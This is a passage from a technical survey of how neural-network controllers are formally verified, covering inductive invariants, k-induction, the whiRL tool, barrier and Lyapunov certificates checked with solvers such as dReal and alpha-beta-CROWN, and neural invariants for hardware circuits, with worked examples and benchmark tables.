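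All 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and so were nearly all the answers. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

No tool solved the docking task, in which a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that drops as it approaches its target. The plant is simple, and simulations suggest that the controller is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the non-linear speed limit. The initial margin is also very small. At the nearest starting point, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396, so even a slight over-estimate of the speed exceeds the limit. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

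Kresse and colleagues solved a harder version of the docking task with a different kind of controller. It divides the state space into cells and applies a single action throughout each cell, so the verifier can look up the action, as it can with Bak and Tran's rounding, instead of bounding a network's output. When the analysis fails, the program changes the action in selected cells and tries again. Kresse and colleagues verified three such controllers from a larger starting region than the competition's, following the spacecraft for more than 850 steps until it docked. Each verification took 15 to 65 minutes. One controller needed no changes, one needed changes in 5 cells, and the third, which had been unsafe in simulation, needed changes in 3,309. The competition's original network remains unverified on the full starting set.

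## Proving safety for all time by induction

The proofs in the previous section cover a fixed number of steps, and every extra step adds work. A proof by induction uses an inductive invariant and requires checking only one step.

### Three queries

For the small loop, let the candidate set be all states with |x| at most 2. The starting states are still those with |x| at most 1, and the safe states are those with |x| at most 3. An inductive invariant must meet three conditions, and the solver searches for a violation of each.

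1. The set contains every starting state. The solver searches for an x with |x| ≤ 1 and |x| > 2.
2. No step leaves the set. The solver searches for values with |x| ≤ 2, u = π(x), x' = 1.2x + u and |x'| > 2.
3. The set contains no unsafe state. The solver searches for an x with |x| ≤ 2 and |x| > 3.

All three queries return UNSAT. Only the step query involves the network. Its worst case is x = 2, where the controller outputs −0.5 and the next state is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9.

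Together the answers prove the loop safe for unlimited time. The loop starts inside the set, and every step from inside the set ends inside it, so every later state is in the set too. Since the set contains no unsafe state, the loop never reaches one. A bounded check of a thousand steps would need a thousand copies of the network, with 2,000 ReLUs in total, while the step query has only two.

The set of all safe states, |x| ≤ 3, fails the step query. The solver returns x = 3, whose successor is 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1. The loop never gets near x = 3 from the starting states, so |x| ≤ 3 holds in every reachable state. The set is therefore an invariant, but not an inductive one. A state like x = 3, which lies in the candidate set but has a successor outside it, is called a counterexample to induction. It rules out the candidate but does not settle whether the system is safe.

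For this loop, the set |x| ≤ c is inductive for every c from 1 to 2.5. At c = 2.5, the worst-case step leads exactly back to 2.5, so even a tiny sensor error could push the state out of the set. At c = 2, the margin is 0.1.

### Assuming several safe steps

If a property is true but not inductive, the engineer can keep the property and strengthen the induction assumption. In k-induction, the solver assumes k consecutive safe states and searches for an unsafe state right after them. The first of these states need not be in the starting set. The proof also needs a bounded check that the first k states of every run from the starting set are safe.

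*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) describes a small counter that can illustrate the benefit of k-induction. The counter starts at 0, goes from 3 back to 0, and otherwise adds 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that it never reaches 7. Ordinary induction fails because 6 leads to 7. With k = 2 the solver finds the run 5, 6, 7, and with k = 3 it finds 4, 5, 6, 7. No state leads to 4, since 3 leads to 0, so at k = 4 the solver returns UNSAT, which completes the proof.

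On the small loop, k-induction fails for every k. Above 0.5 the controller always outputs −0.5, so

x' − 2.5 = 1.2x − 3 = 1.2(x − 2.5).

The distance from 2.5 grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. A run that starts at 2.5 + 0.5/1.2^(k−1) reaches exactly 3 after k − 1 steps and 3.1 on the next, so it has k safe states followed by an unsafe one. For k = 10 the run starts at about 2.597, and for k = 100 it starts less than a hundred-millionth above 2.5. Some tools also require all k states to be different, which guarantees an eventual proof for any safe system with finitely many states. That doesn't help here, because the states in these runs already differ. The proof needs a stronger invariant, such as |x| ≤ 2, for which one step of induction is enough.

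*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) combines k-induction with barrier certificates, which are functions whose sign separates reachable states from unsafe ones.

### whiRL

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) applied bounded model checking to three controllers for computer systems, using their tool whiRL with Marabou as its solver. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) added k-induction in whiRL 2.0.

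The controllers are small:

- Aurora, with 48 neurons, sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet.
- Pensieve, with 384 neurons, chooses the resolution of the next four seconds of a streamed video.
- DeepRM, with 20 neurons, decides which waiting job a computing cluster should start next, or whether to wait.

Aurora's state is a sliding window with one entry for each of the last ten rate decisions. Each entry holds three of the network's 30 inputs: whether delays are growing, how the delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of data sent to data received. At each step the oldest entry drops out and a new one arrives. Nobody has exact equations for the Internet, so whiRL allows the new measurements to take any value that the property permits. An UNSAT answer then holds however the network traffic behaves, though a counterexample may involve traffic that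 never occurs. Consecutive windows must agree on nine of their ten entries, which also shrinks the search.

Most of the properties require that something good eventually happens, for example that Aurora eventually slows down if data keeps getting lost. The first version of whiRL looked for a cycle of states in which the good event never happens, but checking cycles of up to eight steps left longer ones possible. In whiRL 2.0, the solver searches for any k consecutive states without the good event, starting from any state. If there are none, the event happens at least once in every k steps, so the property holds for runs of any length.

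| Controller and property | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, excellent conditions: the rate eventually changes | no violation up to k = 10, seconds | – |
| Aurora, excellent conditions: the rate eventually rises | violated at k = 2, seconds | reported as proved at k = 2, seconds |
| Aurora, heavy loss: the next decision lowers the rate | violated at k = 1, seconds | – |
| Aurora, heavy loss: the rate eventually falls | no violation up to k = 8, hours; timeout after 24 hours at k = 9 | proved at k = 5, about 4.5 hours |
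| Pensieve, fast downloads: the resolution eventually rises above the lowest | violated for k = 2 to 8 | – |
| Pensieve, slow downloads: the resolution eventually drops | no violation for k = 2 to 8, up to an hour | proved at k = 1, about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM, no free resources: no new job starts | violated at k = 1, seconds | opposite proved for a queue of identical jobs, seconds |

The solving time for k-induction grows quickly with k. The proof at k = 5 took four and a half hours, even though five copies of Aurora have only 240 ReLUs in total, fewer than one ACAS Xu network.

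The two papers report conflicting results on whether Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues found a repeating pattern in which the network keeps lowering the rate until it reaches the minimum and then stays there. Amir and colleagues report a proof that the rate does eventually rise. Both results can't be true of the same network, because repeating the pattern gives a run of bad states of any length. Amir and colleagues say the first tool had been unable to settle their property. That fits the weaker property, that the rate eventually changes, so their proof may concern that one.

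The Pensieve proof assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The queries check these times only in steps of 0.1 seconds, not the values in between. The property is also weaker than the one in the first study. It rules out only the highest resolution, whereas the earlier version counted every resolution above the lowest as a failure.

For DeepRM, the first study found cases where the scheduler selects a job to start even though the cluster is full. Amir and colleagues then let resource use take any value and proved that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, the network scores starting the second job above waiting. The earlier counterexamples were therefore typical of its behaviour. The proof concerns a single decision at every level of resource use, so it needs no induction over time.

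*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) criticises whiRL for checking properties only around fixed inputs. The criticism fits the Pensieve queries better than the Aurora ones, some of which cover every ratio of data sent to data received from 2 upwards. The paper's tool, diffRL, compares two copies of a controller on neighbouring inputs across the controller's whole operating range. It can check, for instance, that a rise in packet loss never makes Aurora send much faster. The properties the paper studies most closely, robustness and monotonicity, compare single decisions and do not cover the loop's behaviour over time.

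### Finding a candidate

Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all states it can reach. The hard part is finding one simple enough to write down and check. Amir and colleagues note that no algorithm can do this for every system.

One approach is to fix a template and search for its parameters. For the small loop, the template could be |x| ≤ c. A binary search between 1 and 3 tries c = 2 first, which works. If it continues searching for the largest c, it accepts 2.5 and rejects 2.75.

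Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions, so Amir and colleagues use a similar search to find a limit on how large that cut can be. Their program proposes a limit, Marabou checks whether any allowed input exceeds it, and the program halves the remaining range. The search takes a few seconds. They call the result an invariant, but it limits a single decision and is not an inductive set of states.

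A second search looks for the ratios of data sent to data received at which Aurora always slows down. Several copies of Aurora had reached similar rewards on the same training data, but the search showed that they failed under different conditions. Some failed only when the highest ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest. Others failed only when the ratios rose above a certain level, however much they varied.

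Counterexamples to induction can also guide the search. The program starts with the set of safe states and removes those with a successor outside it. On the small loop, this repeats the backward search from the previous section, whose thresholds approach 2.5 without reaching it, so a program that removes only those states never finishes. To finish, the program has to remove more states than the counterexample requires, for example by shrinking the set to |x| ≤ 2 in one step. If this removes any of the starting states, it has to try again.

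The search can also work outwards from the starting states. After every step, Kresse and colleagues' program checks whether the new reachable set lies entirely inside the previous one, which is their test for a proof over unlimited time. The small loop passes at the first step, because states from −1 to 1 lead to states from −0.7 to 0.7. The first enclosure in the previous section was therefore already a proof for all time. If over-approximation widens the enclosures at every step, the test never succeeds, even if the real states are settling down.

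### Splitting the step query

Once there is a candidate, the step query is usually the hardest to answer, because it contains both the network and the plant. General SMT solvers can express the plant but are slow on the network. When Zhou and Tripakis developed their method, network verifiers were faster on the network, but most could not add a network's input to its output, as a plant like x' = x + 0.1a requires, and they could not express a plant with random behaviour.

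Zhou and Tripakis therefore split the query with an intermediate condition, which they call a bridge. If I is the candidate set, two statements replace the step condition:

- if the state is in I and the network chooses the action, the bridge holds
- if the bridge holds and the plant takes a step, the next state is in I

A network verifier handles the first statement and an SMT solver handles the second. Together they imply the step condition.

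The bridge must constrain the state and action together. In the small loop with I as |x| ≤ 2, the action ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. If the bridge keeps only this range, the solver has to allow for x = 2 together with u = 0.5, which gives a next state of 2.9, outside I. Losing the connection between state and action in this way also makes reachable sets too large. Zhou and Tripakis preserve the connection by dividing I into pieces and bounding the action separately on each. If the solver cannot show that a piece stays inside I, the program halves the piece along every dimension and tries again. The table covers the positive half of the small loop, with exact ranges for the action. The negative half is its mirror image.

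| Piece (x) | Action | Next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −2.9 to 2.9 | split |
| 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 2.4 | split |
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 1.2 | stays inside |
| 1 to 2 | −0.5 | 0.7 to 1.9 | stays inside |

The finished bridge is the list of successful pieces with their actions. The network verifier has computed a valid range of actions for every piece, so the first statement holds without a separate check.

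The same procedure can show that a candidate I is not inductive by finding a piece in which every state leads out of I. For the candidate |x| ≤ 3, seven halvings isolate the piece from about 2.953 to 3, and every state in it leads to a state above 3. Zhou and Tripakis point out that the program might keep splitting forever, although it always stopped in their tests.

The method was tested on an object that moves around a square. The network reads the object's position (x, y) and outputs a movement (a, b), which takes the object to x' = x + 0.1a and y' = y + 0.1b. The object starts with x from 0.3 to 0.4 and y from 0.6 to 0.7, and it must stay in a safe rectangle with x from 0.22 to 0.98 and y from 0.54 to 0.98. The candidate invariant, supplied by hand, is a slightly smaller rectangle with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95. A second version adds noise by multiplying each movement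 by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1.

For comparison, they gave the undivided step query to the SMT solver Z3, with a one-hour limit. In the split version, Z3 handles only the plant, and the engine behind alpha-beta-CROWN bounds the network. Each network has two hidden layers. Times are in seconds, first without noise and then with noise.

| Neurons per layer | Undivided query | Split query |
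|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 / 40 | 0.73 / 0.83 |
| 40 | 114 / 297 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
| 48 | 410 / 3,002 | 0.52 / 0.42 |
| 56 | 1,204 / timeout | 0.42 / 0.46 |
| 64 | timeout / timeout | 0.76 / 0.61 |
| 128 | timeout / timeout | 2.21 / 1.43 |
| 256 | timeout / timeout | 1.68 / 1.18 |
| 512 | timeout / timeout | 3.04 / 2.30 |
| 1,024 | timeout / timeout | 1.94 / 5.23 |

The split method proved the step condition in 17 of the 18 cases. In the remaining case, the noise-free network with 128 neurons per layer, it showed that the candidate is not inductive. That network may still be safe, and it might be possible to prove this with a different rectangle.

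Solving times without splitting rise steeply with network size, but solving times with splitting depend mainly on the number of splits. The largest network needed 38 splits without noise and 102 with it. Part of the difference between the two sets of times comes from using Z3, which also performed poorly in the 2017 Reluplex comparison.

The method would be harder to apply to a plant with more state variables. Each split halves every dimension, so it produces four pieces with two state variables and would produce 4,096 with the 12 state variables of the competition's quadrotor.

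Zhou and Tripakis also tried two reachable-set tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the same systems. NNV analysed 50 steps of the largest noise-free network in a few seconds, but both tools failed on some of the other cases because their enclosures were too large.

### Learning a curved invariant

A rectangle works in these tests because the network moves the object directly. The state of most physical plants also includes velocity, and for them a box is usually the wrong shape. Suppose the next position is p' = p + 0.1v, where v is the velocity, and the candidate set allows p and v between −1 and 1. At p = 1 and v = 1, the next position is 1.1, which is outside the set. The controller can't prevent this, because its force changes only the velocity. The set has to exclude fast outward motion near its edge, so its boundary must slope or curve.

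Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, train a second network to find such a set for a fixed controller. This network is invertible, so it can map each state to new coordinates and back without losing information. The candidate set is always the same cube in the new coordinates. Training adjusts this mapping until steps that start inside the cube also end inside it. The cube then corresponds to a curved set of states in the original coordinates.

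Each training round uses points from the interior and the boundary of the cube, points that a gradient search has pushed as far outside as possible, and difficult boundary points from earlier rounds. The program follows each point for three steps and penalises any that leave the cube. Points that escape on the first step are counterexamples to induction, and the program finds them by sampling rather than with a solver.

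Sampling leaves the points between samples unchecked, so alpha-beta-CROWN then checks the whole cube. It receives a single function that converts a point to ordinary coordinates, runs the controller and the plant for one step, and converts the result back. If every output lies inside the cube, the curved set satisfies the step condition. This check covers the controller and the plant together, which the network verifiers that Zhou and Tripakis tried could not do.

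The method succeeded for all 45 controllers tested. The last column compares each set's volume with the volume of a target box chosen by experts.

| Plant | State variables | Neurons in the controller | Proofs | Volume relative to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 52% to 73% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 128 | 20 of 20 | 3.7% to 150% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 24 | 5 of 5 | 0.016% to 0.025% |

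For comparison, Song and colleagues adapted an earlier method, which found no invariant for any of the 45. That method normally adjusts the controller during the search, but they switched this off, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well the method works as intended.

The tests cover only the step condition. They include no required starting states or unsafe states, so a certifier would still have to check both. The starting states could be the main obstacle for the aircraft. Judging by the average widths, its sets fill only about 0.3% of the smallest box around them, so many ordinary starting positions are likely to fall outside. The proofs also cover the plant only in discrete time. Song and colleagues propose covering the motion between decisions by enlarging the set by a bound on how far the state can move in that time.

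Other recent papers look for controlled invariant sets, in which every state has at least one action that keeps the plant inside, so the set does not depend on a particular controller. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) uses a neural network as the model of the plant. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) combines ordinary plant equations with a network that corrects them. It approximates the largest controlled invariant set from inside and outside with unions of intervals, and it searches a finite number of representative actions instead of infinitely many.

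For the small loop with pushes of at most 0.5, the largest controlled invariant set is |x| ≤ 2.5, because beyond that range even the strongest push cannot stop the lean from growing. This is also the largest inductive set for the clipped controller, so no other controller with the same maximum push could keep the pole up from more starting states.

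## Barrier and Lyapunov functions checked by solvers

The step queries in the previous section assume that the plant moves in steps. A physical plant moves continuously, so it has no next state for a solver to check, but it has a direction of motion at every state. Its state can leave a set only by crossing the boundary, so if the motion points inwards everywhere on the boundary, no run leaves the set. Control engineers describe such a set by the sign of a function and check whether the function rises or falls along the motion.

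### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. Write the closed loop as dx/dt = f(x), where f contains both the plant and the controller. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions:

1. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
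2. B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
3. dB/dt < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The chain rule gives the rate of change in the third condition without anyone having to solve the equations of motion:

dB/dt = Σ (∂B/∂x_i) · f_i(x), summed over the state variables.

A run starts with B at or below 0. The run could reach an unsafe state only if B rose through 0, but B is falling wherever it equals 0. The system is therefore safe for unlimited time.

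The small loop has a continuous counterpart, dx/dt = 0.2x + u, with the same clipped controller. A candidate barrier function is B(x) = x² − 4, which is at most −3 in the starting states, |x| ≤ 1, and above 5 in the unsafe states, |x| > 3. The boundary, where B = 0, is at x = 2 and x = −2. At x = 2 the controller outputs −0.5, so dx/dt = −0.1 and dB/dt = 2 · 2 · (−0.1) = −0.4. By symmetry, dB/dt is the same at x = −2, so B is a barrier certificate.

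The third inequality has to be strict. If dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = x³, then dB/dt = 3x² is 0 at the boundary x = 0, but the state still crosses it.

Li and colleagues use a different form of the third condition. Their function h is positive inside the safe set and negative outside, and they require dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0, for some constant α > 0. The state may approach the boundary, but the rate at which h may decrease shrinks to 0 as h does. The solver has to check more states than the boundary alone, but it doesn't have to locate the boundary first. Since alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, it checks whether every state in a box around the safe set satisfies "h < 0 or dh/dt ≥ −αh".

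A control barrier function is the counterpart of a controlled invariant set. In every state of the set, some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly and the allowed actions form a polytope, the best action is always at a corner, so the verifier only has to compare the corners. For the small loop, the corners are −0.5 and 0.5.

### Lyapunov functions

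A barrier certificate shows that a run never enters the unsafe states, but it doesn't show where the run ends up. A Lyapunov function V also shows that runs settle at an equilibrium, a state where the system stays at rest. V is 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every run, as a pendulum's energy does under friction.

For the small loop, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function. When |x| is at most 0.5, u = −x and dV/dt = −1.6x². For x between 0.5 and 2.5, dV/dt = −x(1 − 0.4x), which is also negative. Every set |x| ≤ c with c below 2.5 is therefore invariant, and every run that starts in one converges to 0. The region of attraction is the set of states from which runs converge.

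The stronger conclusion requires checking more states, because V must fall at every state of the region except the equilibrium, while B only has to fall at the boundary. The region is also harder to check because the sets V ≤ c are usually rounded and a network verifier takes boxes. According to Li and colleagues, requiring V to fall throughout the box is likely to fail even when V is valid. They instead check whether every state in the box satisfies "V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by at least a fraction κ and the next state is still in the box". In continuous time, they also require the motion to point inwards wherever the region touches a side of the box.

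The same approach covers adversarial disturbances. Suppose each step lowers V by at least a fraction κ, but the disturbance can raise it by as much as v. At V = ρ the decrease is at least κρ, so the set V ≤ ρ remains invariant if v ≤ κρ. For the original small discrete-time loop, take V = |x| and ρ = 2. The contraction is weakest at x = 2, where the state falls to 1.9, so κ = 0.05. The condition then allows any disturbance up to 0.1 per step, the same margin that the inductive set |x| ≤ 2 had.

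### Training a candidate and searching for violations

For a long time, engineers mostly searched for polynomial barrier certificates, using sum-of-squares optimisation. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, note that this technique handles only polynomial plants and limits the certificate's shape. A neural network can represent many more shapes, but nobody can tell by inspection whether it satisfies the barrier conditions.

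The usual method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

1. Sample states and train a network until it satisfies the conditions at all of them.
2. Have a solver search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and go back to step 1.
4. If the solver returns UNSAT for every condition, stop.

Suppose training on a few samples from the small loop produces B(x) = x² − 7.84, whose boundary is at |x| = 2.8. The solver returns the counterexample x = 2.8, where the lean grows by 0.06 per unit of time, so B is rising. With that state in the training data, the next candidate might have its boundary at |x| = 2.2, which passes the solver's check.

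The proof rests only on the final UNSAT answers, because training examines only finitely many states. The candidate can come from any source. *LLM2Cert* (2026), for instance, takes candidates from language models and checks them with an SMT solver or in Lean. A wrong candidate wastes time, but it cannot produce a false proof as long as the checker is sound.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) separates the proof rule, which lists the conditions, from the certificate, the function that meets them. In 2021, Alessandro Abate and colleagues released FOSSIL, a tool that runs the loop for both Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates, and a second version followed in 2024. Alec Edwards and colleagues train a controller and its certificate together, so the proof covers that specific controller and doesn't just show that suitable actions exist.

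Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, also train both networks together. Solver calls take a lot of computation, so their program first looks for violations with methods that take less. One is the gradient search that alpha-beta-CROWN also starts with. Another uses a swarm of points that share the worst violation found so far, which still works where the gradient vanishes. The program calls the solver only when these searches find no violation.

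### dReal and its weakened answer

The solver in that last step is dReal, an SMT solver for formulas with functions such as sine, exponential and tanh. If the plant and the certificate involve only polynomials, a solver like Z3 can in principle decide every query exactly. No algorithm can decide every query that involves sines or tanh over an unbounded region. dReal therefore works on bounded regions, and one of its two possible answers is weaker than an exact solver's.

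dReal searches box by box, as branch and bound does. If interval arithmetic shows that a constraint cannot hold anywhere in a box, dReal discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box. The search stops when no boxes remain or one has become smaller than a chosen precision.

dReal answers either UNSAT or delta-satisfiable. UNSAT means that the original formula has no solution. Delta-satisfiable means only that a relaxed formula may hold, in which every constraint t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ for a small tolerance δ that the user picks. Since the query describes a violation, dReal can reject a valid certificate but cannot approve an invalid one, apart from bugs. After a delta-satisfiable answer, the user can evaluate the conditions at points in the returned box to check whether any point is a real violation. Hu and colleagues' program does this before it adds new states to the training data.

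A tolerance of δ = 0.001 does not change the result for the small loop's barrier certificate. B falls at a rate of 0.4 on the boundary and at nearly the same rate close to it, so the relaxed formula also has no solution, and dReal returns UNSAT. Lyapunov functions are harder to check because their conditions hold with almost no margin near the equilibrium.

### The gap around the origin

For the plant dx/dt = −x, V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function because its rate of change, dV/dt = 2x · (−x) = −2x², is negative for every x other than 0. dReal searches for a violation, meaning an x ≠ 0 with −2x² ≥ 0. With δ = 0.001, the relaxed constraint is −2x² ≥ −0.001, and every x with |x| below about 0.022 satisfies it. dReal can't rule these states out, although none of them violates the original condition. For the other condition, V > 0, the same relaxation leaves a slightly wider range, with |x|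 up to about 0.032.

Reducing the tolerance δ narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. The gap's width shrinks only with the square root of δ, so making δ a hundred times smaller makes the gap ten times narrower, and the solver has to check many more boxes. The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the query and treat it separately.

Inside the ball, the plant is almost linear. Hu and colleagues write the closed loop as dz/dt = Az + g(z), where A is a matrix and the remainder g(z) is at most proportional to |z|². If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the linear part pulls the state towards 0. There is then a quadratic function W(z) = zᵀPz with

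dW/dt ≤ −q|z|² + K|z|³,

where q measures the strength of the pull and K bounds the effect of the remainder. The right-hand side is negative whenever 0 < |z| < q/K. For dx/dt = −x + x² and W = x², for example, the rate is −2x² + 2x³, so q and K are both 2 and the pull wins for |x| below 1. A solver could check everything from 0.1 outwards and leave the rest to this calculation.

The proof uses V until the state enters the excluded ball and W from then on. A run could briefly leave the ball again while W falls, so the ball must also lie inside a set W ≤ c on which W is known to fall. This gives a maximum radius for the ball.

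Hu and colleagues used the method on two plants with three state variables each. The controller and the Lyapunov function were networks with one hidden layer of 80 tanh neurons, and δ was 0.0001. dReal returned UNSAT outside the ball for both plants.

| Plant | Radius of the excluded ball | Largest radius allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos | 0.1 | 0.8277 |
| Iron ball held up by a magnet | 0.04 | 0.0617 |

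The proof has a weak point inside the ball, where it relies on an estimate of the constant K. K depends on the largest second derivatives of the closed loop, which the program estimates from many sample points and can therefore underestimate. The samples also come only from the excluded ball, while the argument needs the bound on a somewhat larger set. For the Lorenz system, the true K would have to be more than eight times the estimate to invalidate the proof, but for the magnet a factor of 1.6 would be enough. Computing a guaranteed bound on the second derivatives, for instance with interval arithmetic, would fix this.

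The local analysis is often unnecessary when only safety is needed. Li and colleagues leave out a small set V ≤ c_1 around the equilibrium and prove that every run from the larger set V ≤ c_2 enters the small set and stays there. If the small set contains no unsafe states, runs don't need to converge inside it to be safe.

### Exact checks of ReLU barrier functions

A certificate built from ReLUs has kinks where its derivative, and therefore the rate dB/dt, is undefined. Some earlier methods assigned the ReLU a derivative of 0 or 1 at the kink. Ren and colleagues criticise this as not rigorous and prove a condition that avoids the problem. A ReLU network is linear on each of its regions, with a fixed slope w. If the network is positive on the safe side, the set is an invariant if and only if w · f(x) ≥ 0 on the part of the boundary within each region that the boundary properly crosses, including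 the region's edges.

Their program draws a line from a starting state to an unsafe state and halves it repeatedly until it finds a piece of the boundary. From there it moves into the neighbouring regions that the boundary also crosses, until it finds no new ones. For each region, it first runs an optimiser to look for a violation. If the optimiser finds none and the plant is nonlinear, dReal has to prove that none exists.

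The program checked 24 candidate certificates on four plants, proving 17 valid and finding violations in the other 7. An earlier exact method, by Hongchao Zhang and colleagues, confirmed only five and was inconclusive or ran out of memory on the rest. That method also checks every combination of regions that meet at a point, and ten such regions have 1,023 combinations. The table shows some of the results. The plants have no neural controller, so all the neurons are in the certificate.

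| State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 3.9 | valid |
| 2 | 96, 96 | 774 | invalid |
| 3 | 32 | 5.3 | valid |
| 3 | 96, 96 | 19,686 | valid |
| 4 | 32 | 88 | valid |
| 4 | 48 | 9,993 | valid |
| 6 | 8, 8 | 348 | valid |
| 6 | 20 | 19,842 | valid |
| 6 | 12, 12 | 31,113 | invalid |

The paper gives the times without a unit. If they are in seconds, the longest run took 8.6 hours, for a network with 24 neurons. The times grow steeply, but the rows do not isolate the effect of dimension, because the plant with four variables is linear and the other three are nonlinear.

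### Checks with bound propagation

Alpha-beta-CROWN can check the same conditions with linear bounds and branch and bound. For continuous-time systems, it must bound the derivatives of V as well as V itself. It bounds the derivatives by adding the chain-rule calculation to the network as extra nodes and treating them like any others. Li and colleagues provide an interface that accepts dReal's commands, so users can switch solvers by changing one line of a script.

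The cersyve benchmark in the annual verification competition consists of such checks. Kaulen and colleagues describe nine control tasks, each with two certificates, one from initial training and one that the designers fine-tuned. The designers merged the certificate, the controller, the plant and the safety constraints into a single network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, which an ordinary network verifier can read. The verifier must show that the certificate respects the safety constraint and that the set it defines is invariant. The query covers the entire bounded state space, in two to six dimensions, whereas most image benchmarks cover a small neighbourhood of one image.

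In another competition benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, verifiers must determine whether a Lyapunov function decreases on a ring c_1 < V(x) < c_2 for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. This is the small drone network on which PyRAT settled few queries. The benchmark replaces the sines and cosines in the drone's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so a proof applies to the approximation.

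How a certificate is trained affects how hard it is to check. According to Li and colleagues, CEGIS often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that satisfy the conditions but are slow to verify. Certified training can instead lower a guaranteed bound on the worst violation in each box of states, splitting any box whose bound stops improving. For the planar drone, this produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one from CEGIS.

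Kranzlmüller and colleagues drop the separate check. Their program encloses the starting states, the unsafe states and the boundary in sets, and passes these through the network as zonotopes. The loss has one part for each of the three barrier conditions. Each part is 0 only if the guaranteed bounds satisfy its condition, with a margin where the inequality is strict, so a total loss of 0 proves that all three conditions hold.

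The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so in every round the program has to enclose it again by splitting the state space and discarding every piece where the network's output cannot be 0. The enclosure need not be exact. For the small loop, suppose it places one boundary point only somewhere between 1.9 and 2.1. The factor 2x is then between 3.8 and 4.2, and the speed 0.2x − 0.5 between −0.12 and −0.08. Their product is at most −0.304, so B falls on the whole interval, including the true boundary at 2. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that the method scales well with the number of state variables and handles plants with non-polynomial equations.

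### Networks as invariants for hardware designs

The same loop works for digital circuits, which move in steps and have finitely many states. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025) train a network that assigns a whole number to each state of a circuit. The states numbered κ or less form the invariant. Within it, the number never rises as the circuit runs, and it falls whenever the circuit passes through a state that counts against the desired property. A whole number with a lower limit can fall only finitely often, so the proof can also cover liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

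A mixed-integer solver chooses integer weights, and an SMT solver for binary arithmetic then checks the candidate on all states. Because the arithmetic is exact, this check needs no tolerance like dReal's. The training data starts out empty, and every example comes from a violation that the SMT solver found. Adding random samples at the start made almost no difference.

The tests covered 634 tasks from 11 parameterised circuit designs, with five hours per task. The table compares the number of solved tasks with that of the best established tool.

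| Type of property | Tasks | Neural invariants | Best established tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | 206 |
| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 180 |
| Safety and liveness | 209 | 172 | 154 |

The networks bring no gain on tasks that only require proving safety. Two older tools, ABC and nuXmv, solved every such task, while the neural method failed on 16, all from a single design that implements a communication protocol. The networks help when a proof needs both an invariant and a measure of progress. They are tiny. The program begins with a linear function and, if that fails, adds neurons one at a time, for up to five attempts. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the tasks, compared with 87% when the program could add neurons.

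### What limits the dimension

Most of the continuous plants in these tests have between two and six state variables, mainly because the number of boxes needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with the number of variables. Covering a space from −1 to 1 in every direction with boxes of side 0.1 takes 400 boxes for two variables, 64 million for six and 25.6 billion for eight. Branch and bound uses large boxes wherever the bounds allow it, so real searches need far fewer. But where a condition holds only narrowly, as near an equilibrium, the boxes have to be small in every direction.

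The third condition of a barrier certificate only has to hold on the boundary, which has one fewer dimension, but this does not change the overall growth. For ReLU certificates, the number of linear regions that the boundary crosses also grows with the number of neurons and state variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* states that most existing methods scale poorly to deep networks because SMT solving has exponential complexity. Training with CEGIS also becomes harder in many dimensions, because random samples become sparse and the solver has to find more of the violations.

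Plants with a helpful structure can escape this growth. One of the test problems in *LLM2Cert* is a chain of eight variables that starts with each variable between −0.15 and 0.15 and moves in time steps of 1/200. Each variable affects only its neighbours. A suitable certificate can be found by hand:

V = ½ Σ ln(1 + x_i²) over the odd-numbered variables + ½ Σ x_i² over the even-numbered ones.

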